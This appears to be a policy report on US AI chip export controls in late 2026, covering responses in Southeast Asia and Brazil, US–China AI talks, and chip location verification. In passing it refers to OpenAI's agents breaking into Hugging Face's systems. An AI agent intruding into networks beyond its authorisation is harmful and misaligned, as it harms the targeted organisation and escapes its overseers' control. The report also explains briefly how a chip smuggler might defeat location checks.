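Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia. Industry sources think about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could cut 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points at worst, assuming a six-month disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effect and said "We will comply" with whatever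 rules the relevant country sets.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that buyers must follow the rule but that the United States should vet them and inform Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that his deputy promised a review of past shipments under Malaysian law, with help from customs. Members of parliament also questioned the export-control clause in the country's trade pact with the United States.

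Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure and looking for ways to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that local operators will need licences under the rule, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google will not.

Singapore also had a grievance about American cooperation. Josephine Teo, its digital minister, said her government began investigating the cloud company Megaspeed on its own in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested too. Singapore then asked for American help in checking Megaspeed's declarations about where its servers had gone. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore got very little information from Supermicro, the American company it believes was involved in the sales, and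 told its American counterparts so. Teo declined to speculate about why American investigators might hold information back. On this account, BIS put Singapore on a list of risky places while Singapore was waiting for help with the case that contributed most to the listing.

Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said her government respected other countries' decisions, but that Indonesia was a friend of the United States, was nonaligned, and used its chips within international law (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). The newspaper's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned more bluntly that the country could become "collateral damage" just as data centres had begun to attract large investments.

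On 27 November Meutya announced three steps, according to *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026), an article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos. Ministries will agree on a common position, officials will enforce digital rules more strictly, and the government will talk to the United States about licences. She also asked data centres to know their customers and their customers' "workload", meaning what they use the computing for. This is closer to an activity-based control than most of the American rule is, but so far it is only a request.

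A few days before the rule came out, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said that American policy was unlikely to affect Thailand, according to the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口*. After Thailand appeared on the list, Kirida Bhaopichitr, a vice minister for commerce, promised to act against data centres that re-export chips and warned that new projects without American approval might never be finished.

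Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the effect of the US rule restricting chip sales. Unnamed officials said the government might contest the rule, but that the matter had caused no great alarm. They reasoned that the United States controls the supply of these chips and so has great influence over who can buy them (Folha de Pernambuco, *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*). ABES, which represents about 2,000 software and technology firms, was more concerned and said the exemption for American-owned buyers could create unequal competition (Exame, *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA*, 2026). The rule could also affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026).

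### What Malaysia will ask data centres to disclose

Malaysia has gone furthest in changing its own law. Since July 2025 it has required a permit before high-performance American AI chips can leave the country. On 12 November 2026, four days before the American rule, Johari announced that data centres would also have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. His reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), was that some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them.

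Johari later said the requirement would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A data centre full of uncontrolled chips would have nothing to declare, so the requirement will help BIS find controlled chips but won't show how much AI computing Malaysia hosts. A register meant to prevent catastrophes would count every large cluster, whoever made the chips.

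It may not help BIS much either. Tom's Hardware argued that nobody can tell how many chips a building holds from its electricity use alone, and noted that Johari hadn't said whether operators must give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without serial numbers, an official who counts 8,000 chips in a hall can't tell whether they are the same 8,000 that arrived. Some operators supply only the building and the power, and may not know who uses the computers inside. The government doesn't expect to bring a data-centre bill to parliament until 2027, while the American rule is already in force.

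### What makes a denial regime legitimate

States that withhold a technology from other countries need those countries' help with enforcement, because the goods pass through their ports and sit in their buildings. BIS has few agents overseas, though it can threaten other governments. Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) lists the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, limits on other kinds of chips and a lower rank in the American export-control system. But a customs officer who looks for smuggled servers only because of a threat probably won't look very hard. A denial regime is legitimate if the states it restricts have good reasons of their own to uphold it.

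Four things give other countries reason to accept American control of chips: a shared fear of what the controls are meant to prevent, rules that treat similar cases the same way, a say in those rules, and something in return for complying. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the usual model.

| Condition | NPT | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Most members fear a neighbour with nuclear weapons | BIS mainly cites China's military and Chinese evasion |
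| Consistent rules | One rule for all members without nuclear weapons, another for five states that have them | Licences depend on location and ownership, and BIS can change the list of countries at any time |
| A voice | States negotiated the text and review it every five years | BIS issues rules and invites comments |
| Something in return | Peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise to work towards disarmament | Chips for approved buyers, under licences |

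American chip policy does worst at giving other countries a say in the rules. BIS put the November rule into force before taking comments, which it will accept until 19 January. Brazil's government, for example, can ask for changes, but it has no vote and no agreed way to appeal.

Inconsistency is another serious weakness of the controls. The Commerce Department has approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for buyers in China, yet a Brazilian hospital now needs a licence for the same chips because they might end up in China. The exemption for American-owned companies is easier to defend, since BIS can punish a company in Seattle more easily than one in São Paulo. But a subsidiary in Malaysia can rent chips to a Chinese customer whether or not its owner is American, so the separate limit on rented computing also applies to American operators.

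American officials could make a much stronger case for their policy by appealing to dangers that all countries share. Brazil has little reason to fear China's army, but it has as much reason as anyone to fear an AI system that hacks hospitals or helps someone make a virus. BIS, however, considers who owns a data centre's customers rather than how dangerous their work is.

The NPT is far from a perfect model. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years after promising to pursue disarmament, which many other members resent. India never signed the treaty, yet in 2008 the nuclear suppliers exempted it from their trade rules, largely because the United States wanted them to. Still, almost every country remains a member, which suggests that states will tolerate an unequal regime if it protects them and gives them something in return.

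Defenders of the chip controls can fairly object to the comparison with the NPT. States that joined the treaty gave up a weapon they could have built, so they were owed something in return. Nobody gives up anything when they are refused an American chip, and no country has a right to buy one. This objection is a good answer to a Malaysian company that complains about a slow licence. It is weaker when BIS applies American law to chips made in Taiwan and used in Malaysia, and expects Malaysian officials to help, because Malaysia is then giving something up.

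Belfield has proposed a treaty that would supply some of the missing parts. Any state with certified rules for frontier AI could import the best chips, and the certifying agency would promote research and share the benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps its members with nuclear power.

Belfield observes that the supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear goods. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This concentration would make a chip treaty easier to enforce, but it also gives the United States less reason to offer one. The nuclear powers had to bargain because many countries could have learned to build a bomb, whereas hardly any can build an advanced chip.

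### Who has the computing power, and what the others ask for

Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. Epoch AI's customs data give a lower figure, about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and almost none were in Africa or South America.

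Few countries could catch up by spending more, since the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski think smaller states can realistically control how they run models and handle data, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend pooling resources by region, keeping open models as a fallback and negotiating guarantees of access.

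Governments in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) have asked for a share of the technology far more often than for limits on it. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, with more than 140 co-sponsors and no votes against. It called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which is hard to reconcile with ranking countries for chip sales. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that September, asked the secretary-general to look for ways to finance AI skills and computing in poorer countries. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent.

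None of these texts is binding, and they rarely specify who would pay. They also cast doubt on safety advocates' common assumption that a country without frontier AI would naturally favour restricting it. A government with almost no AI chips may worry more about being left out than about a catastrophe. It would probably be more willing to join a control regime that gave its hospitals and universities access to computing.

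In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. After the November 2026 US rule, the Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and the commerce ministry said the measures could disrupt global chip supplies, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

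China's strongest offer to other countries is its open models, which anyone can download and no government can easily take back. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from two Anthropic models made them more attractive. But China can't offer many chips, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's. China also doesn't reject export controls in principle. In October 2025 it announced export rules on rare earths that covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, then suspended them the next month in a trade truce.

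### Why many governments accept the controls

Accepting American controls is often a reasonable choice. Nvidia's chips are better than the alternatives, most AI developers already know its software, and a government that builds on one supplier's technology avoids the cost of maintaining two systems. Countries that rely on American troops or weapons, as Poland and Japan do, also have their own reasons to want the United States ahead of China. The Gulf states gave up Chinese equipment in exchange for far more computing power than they could have had otherwise.

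Some governments also want to stop smuggling for their own reasons. Singapore opened its Megaspeed investigation before it knew that BIS was interested, because false customs declarations are a crime there and its economy depends on foreign companies trusting its paperwork, including the roughly 6,000 American companies that operate there. Opening the investigation unprompted is better evidence of support than a minister's promise to comply.

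Malaysia's enforcement followed pressure more closely. On 10 November Johari said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Three days later, after the scandal had grown, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking whether imported chips had left the country. Brazilian officials' remark about American control of supply also sounds more like resignation than agreement.

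A single supplier is attractive only if it is dependable, and by late November the five governments had reasons to doubt that. On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, which would hurt countries that follow the chip rules as much as those that don't. Six days later, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had paused shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. American officials had not yet explained clearly how cloud companies should apply for licences, although the 90 days for getting one had begun. Kirida, the Thai vice minister, had already promised to police re-exports. She said, "We will have to discuss with the U.S ..."

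## Do the controls help or hinder a US–China agreement on compute?

Chip controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI, but they make it harder for the United States to accept a limit on compute. An equal limit would end the leading country's advantage, which American officials designed the controls to increase. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, that they should hold a dialogue on AI, and that they need a channel for AI incidents. Neither has reported discussing a limit on compute.

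### Three views of the controls

Critics think the controls hinder an agreement in two ways. Chinese leaders who believe the United States wants to hold their country back have little reason to trust an American promise of restraint. And the further ahead the United States gets, the more it would give up by accepting the same limit as China.

Supporters answer that China has no reason to negotiate over compute if it can buy all the chips it wants, and that a shortage gives Beijing something to gain from a deal and Washington something to offer. Dario Amodei relies on this argument in his plan for democracies to build a lead and then bargain from it.

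Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that the AI race and human control of military AI were "two very different" things (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He said the United States had to stay ahead in the race, and that the agreement on human control had nothing to do with competition.

These views lead to different predictions. If controls destroy trust, China should abandon the talks or harden its position after each new one. If they create bargaining power, China should offer concessions on AI in return for chips. If the matters are separate, the talks should carry on whatever happens to chips. Here are the main steps since 2024, with an American decision on chips from around the same time:

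| Step | What it produced | Decision on chips | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | An exchange of views | US revoked some licences to sell chips to Huawei a week earlier | None reported |
| Lima summit, November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | New controls on memory 16 days later | None reported |
| Chinese companies' pledge, December 2024 | Voluntary safety commitments | The same memory controls, earlier that month | None |
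| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Mainly trade measures | Nearly 880,000 chips approved for China by then | None reported |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule extended with the trade truce | None reported |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Spoken understanding on military AI | Limits on rented chips took effect the same day | None reported |

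### The talks under Biden

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, a month after BIS tightened its chip rules. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the controls, co-led the American delegation. American officials said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not open to negotiation. In Geneva they raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about the restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

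China used part of a safety meeting to protest about chips, which is some evidence for the critics. But the Americans had ruled out the exchange that supporters of the controls hope for.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares this promise with the later understanding on military AI. The United States had to change little, because American policy already required a human in the loop. Neither government withdrew the promise during the next round of the chip dispute, when BIS issued new controls on memory on 2 December and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day.

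Later that month, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, pledged to test their models for safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries on the need for safeguards. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, is more sceptical. It points to official standards from March 2025 that ten of the signatories helped to write. The standards list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One sample question set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

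Both readings can be right, because a company that tests its models for political content can also test whether they help with biological weapons. But American negotiators could not assume that a Chinese promise of "safety" covered the dangers they had in mind. The pledge did not limit the size of training runs, and its timing suggests only that new chip controls don't stop Chinese companies from making voluntary commitments.

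### From New York to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their Beijing summit in May led to a Board of Trade and a general framework for stable relations. AI became a formal subject in September, as American company leaders were calling for slower development.

Before the Washington summit, Bessent said he was willing to talk with China about shared risks, including those from open-weight and closed models. The Chinese news site Guancha, which relayed his remarks from Axios, also reported that China's foreign ministry had rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against spreading panic. So Beijing, like Trump, was not eager to limit the pace of development.

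Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then held the first AI dialogue in New York, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to China's CCTV News. At the summit that followed, their presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In both texts, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but they do not mention chips or limits on training.

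An incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack by the American government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the two sides would first have to decide what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call.

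On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described what negotiators might do next. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three tasks:

- agreeing on categories of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
- deciding which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it doesn't
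- placing AI in a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say

The plan is more demanding than a hotline because it includes consequences for failing to report. It doesn't include compute, and neither did Bessent's plans for November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new limits on rented chips took effect. In its account of the meeting, China called for keeping AI under human control and did not mention American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.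 He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff (2026) reports.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement on military AI does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. Centrum.cz points out that nobody has explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers more kinds of military action than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but is less clear.

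聯合新聞網 reported that officials had scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, but by 4 December there was no public report that it had taken place. АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the expected topics.

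So far the record mostly fits the view that chip controls and AI talks are separate, since the talks continued through every new restriction. But the institutions involved overlap. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, his department helped write the November chip rule, and the dialogue began inside trade consultations. The governments keep the subjects apart by choosing what to discuss. They can do that when negotiating a hotline, but not when negotiating an agreement on compute, because chip controls help determine how much compute each side has.

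### How the controls look from China

China's Commerce Ministry has treated the new rule as a breach of the trade truce, saying it violated understandings between the two leaders and threatening countermeasures. On 1 December the ministry described the limits on remote access as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and interfere in China's cooperation with other countries, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

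The ministry's actions were milder at first. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although it could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, explained that American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided, but said China could still act later (quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). A week later China announced export controls on some robots and their parts, which take effect on 29 December.

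The controls may still harm trust despite this response. Xi has his own reasons for calm, including a Communist Party congress in 2027, and he may think that Trump will relax the rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warmth towards Trump as a strategy for slowing further controls. If that is right, the controls have made Beijing keener to talk to Trump, though not yet about limiting AI.

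Scholars in China doubt that summits can do much more. Zhu Feng, head of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, said the Shenzhen meeting would not change the American decision to compete strategically with China. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, would judge the summits by whether they lead to working arrangements that can settle disputes without the presidents.

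Xiao, also at Tsinghua, thinks that treating AI as a security contest makes cooperation harder but also makes talks on military AI and infrastructure security more urgent. She adds that outside restrictions are speeding up China's efforts to build its own technology. If she is right, the controls may not give the US lasting bargaining power, because American chips will be worth less to China as its own improve.

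In the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Abiri suggested that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This may be easier to agree on than compute, because China already reviews public AI services before release and testing would reduce the American lead much less than a ceiling on compute would.

### What the controls have bought so far

The United States has already traded chip controls for Chinese concessions. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how this happened twice in 2025:

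1. In April China put several rare earths under export control in response to Trump's tariffs. It stopped exporting rare earths entirely in mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's AI chips.
2. The United States restricted exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics.
3. In June China agreed to license rare-earth exports. The United States lifted its new restrictions and agreed to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20.
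4. In the autumn the two sides suspended the Affiliates Rule and China's latest rare-earth controls together.

This is good evidence that China will make concessions to escape American controls. But its concession was to resume supplying minerals that it had only just cut off. American officials did not ask for anything on AI safety, so we can't tell from the trades what China would have offered on it.

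American officials have not told China which safety measures would earn it more chips. If Beijing expects the restrictions to stay whatever it does, it has no reason to offer safety measures. The Biden administration refused to negotiate over its restrictions, and the Trump administration has allowed H200 sales without asking what buyers will train. A Chinese negotiator is unlikely to accept a ceiling on training in return for chips that are already for sale. The United States could still offer Blackwell chips or easier access to rented chips, but that would shrink its lead.

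The offer of chips may also lose value over time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own chip industry. Chatham House argues that it is outdated to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. If so, the United States would do better to offer chips in exchange for safety measures soon than to wait.

CSIS warns that trading away export controls damages their credibility. An ally that restricts its own exports at Washington's request may find that Washington has dropped the same restriction in return for rare earths. CSIS therefore wants controls to go back to protecting security. It also wants the United States and China to negotiate rules on how each side lists companies, checks final users and applies its export-control law abroad. Such rules would not limit AI, but if Washington kept them, China might take an American promise on compute more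 seriously.

### The Cold War comparison

The West embargoed the Soviet Union for more than forty years and still signed arms treaties with it. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members kept common lists of goods, including advanced computers and machine tools, that they would not sell to communist countries without the group's consent.

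Arms control went ahead alongside the embargo. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of a Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS in protest at the trials of dissidents. Eleven months later he and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, though the US Senate never ratified it. In 1987 Americans were furious to learn that a subsidiary of Toshiba had sold the Soviets machines for making quieter submarine propellers. That December President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles.

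These cases count against the claim that an embargo makes serious agreements impossible, but they don't show that the embargo led the Soviets to negotiate. When Congress openly made normal trade terms depend on freer emigration from the Soviet Union, Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975.

The parallel is weaker for compute. CoCom restricted computers and machine tools, while the treaties limited missiles, which the Soviet Union could build in large numbers. The embargo therefore had little direct effect on the treaties' missile limits. The United States now withholds from China the same AI chips whose use an agreement would limit, so every new control changes how much a given ceiling would constrain each side.

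The balance of power was also different. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear forces by 1972, when they signed SALT I, the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. The main treaty from a period of clear American superiority was the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended it to the Senate partly because it would prolong the American technological lead. A country that is ahead may therefore sign a limit that preserves its advantage. The Soviet Union signed although it was behind, but the treaty still allowed it to test underground and build missiles, and it built many over the next decade.

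China has more economic power over the United States than the Soviet Union ever had. It could respond to chip controls by withholding rare earths, which gives both sides more to bargain with and more ways to escalate.

### Why an equal ceiling costs the leader more

Hawks object that an equal ceiling would hold back American developers first. If the two countries set it at the size of the biggest American training run so far, the United States would lose its whole lead by the time Chinese developers reached the ceiling, before China had given up anything.

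To see how the lead affects each side's choice, suppose that each government thinks the lower risk of catastrophe is worth as much to it as six months of lead. The number is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it:

leader's gain = 6 − lead

laggard's gain = 6 + lead

| American lead | United States gains | China gains | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 6.5 months | −0.5 | 12.5 | 12 |
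| 10 months | −4 | 16 | 12 |

The combined gain from an agreement is 12 however long the US lead is, but a longer lead gives China more reason to sign and the United States less. Supporters of the controls are therefore right that a shortage of chips can make China want a deal, and critics are right that a longer lead can make the United States refuse one.

Trump has said something close to this. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice the six and a half months that tests of the two countries' models suggest. In this example, a president who used the measured figure would be almost indifferent to the ceiling, while one who believed the lead was 18 months would think it a terrible deal.

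Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in the US lead in AI makes him more willing to hold talks on the technology, but that an arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The United States can discuss incidents and testing without giving up its lead, as it would have to under a ceiling on compute.

In principle China could compensate the United States. With a ten-month lead, any concession worth between 4 and 16 months of lead would leave both sides better off. China could offer secure supplies of rare earths or open its data centres to inspectors first. The agreement could also set different ceilings for the two countries. Allowing American training runs about 2.35 times as large as Chinese ones would preserve a four-month lead, according to the formula that converts a compute advantage into months and assuming equally good algorithms.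 The United States would break even, losing six months of lead and gaining six months' worth of safety.

An openly unequal ceiling on compute would be hard for any Chinese leader to defend. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Many of its naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Americans have also disliked unequal limits. After SALT I let the Soviet Union keep 1,618 launchers for land-based long-range missiles against 1,054 American ones, Congress asked that a future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits.

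The American negotiators had accepted the lower number because the United States had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile. An AI agreement could use the same approach, with one ceiling on training for both countries and no limit on the total number of chips. The United States would keep its advantage in running finished models, and China could tell its public it had accepted the same rule as the Americans. China would still have to trust the United States to keep its word, which is harder when China's Commerce Ministry is accusing Washington of breaking the trade truce by introducing a new chip rule.

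## Could the tools of chip denial be used to verify an agreement?

Some of the tools could help, but they would not be enough. The United States has built or proposed ways to find out where its chips are and who is using them. Verifying an agreement with China to limit compute would also require a reliable count of each country's chips, a way to find hidden data centres and a way to tell what the chips are computing. Engineers are still years away from good tools for that last task. China also distrusts American checking tools, and in 2025 it questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the company's chips.

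### What denial has built so far

An export control depends mostly on who has a chip, while a mutual limit on training would depend on what the chip computes. Using an H100 to run a shopping site in Shenzhen may violate an export control but would comply with a mutual limit. Using one in Texas for an oversized training run would violate the mutual limit but not the export control.

The effort to keep chips from China has produced four kinds of tool:

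- A chip registry lists each chip, its owner and its location. A bill now before Congress would let the Commerce Department keep one for exported chips.
- Customer checks tell a seller or cloud company who is using the chips. BIS's November 2026 rule requires them for data centres abroad.
- In data-centre declarations, owners report their chips or electricity use. Malaysia plans to require them, and President Biden's executive order required them for very large American clusters until 2025.
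- Location verification lets a chip prove that it is near a particular place.

### How a chip's reply shows where it is

The usual method of location verification times how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the "landmark servers" that send the messages, which are computers in known places. It works like this:

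1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that the right chip answered.
4. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows at most 150 km of distance.

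greatest possible distance (km) = 150 × reply time (milliseconds)

Suppose a seller has declared a chip to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,200 km of Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply, so this one cannot be there.

A slow reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. The method can show that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away, so it needs servers near every big group of data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

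A smuggler can't cheat by passing the message on to a chip in China, because the detour takes extra time. But he could extract the secret key and put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would answer in the chip's place. Ansari notes that the security features on current chips weren't designed to resist someone who physically has the chip. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. Officials would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

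Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. To move one machine unnoticed, someone would have to move the whole group. This reveals less about where the owner keeps its chips, which would also make it less useful to an inspector.

Technology for locating chips is fairly easy to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that a small team of software engineers built a working version for the H100 in a few weeks, using publicly available software. In principle, the method could therefore also locate chips that Nvidia has already exported.

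### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks or something similar. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill also included the act by November.

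On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measure needed to go into the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the measure had changed very little. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican and the bill's main sponsor in the House, offered text there in June that shows how the system would work (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be an audit at the customer's site, a regular statement from a trusted company that it still had all its chips, or a location check with landmark servers. Commerce could keep a record of each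 chip's location and current user, and could vary the requirements by region and company.

Several limits in Huizenga's text matter for any future agreement. The bill doesn't tell Commerce to require kill switches, which would let someone turn off a chip remotely, or location checks that need hardware changes. It doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness.

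The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. That is cheap, but ten people could do little more than handle the paperwork.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the bill, calling its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

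Nvidia had already built a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, it announced that it would make some foreign cloud companies use the tool so that the Commerce Department could audit them. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The new requirement applies only to "neoclouds" from outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*.

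### What an agreement would need to know

A government that accepted a limit on AI training would want to know how many chips the other side has, whether it has undeclared data centres, and what its chips are computing. The tools of chip denial help mostly with counting chips.

| Tool | How many chips? | Hidden sites? | What are they computing? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
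| Chip registry | Exported American chips only | No | No | Proposed in the Chip Security Act |
| Customer checks | No | No | A little, since a provider may learn what customers do | In force for many data centres abroad |
| Data-centre declarations | Only what owners report | No | No | Planned in Malaysia; American duty revoked |
| Location verification | Confirms chips already on a list | Only if a chip stops answering | No | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips |

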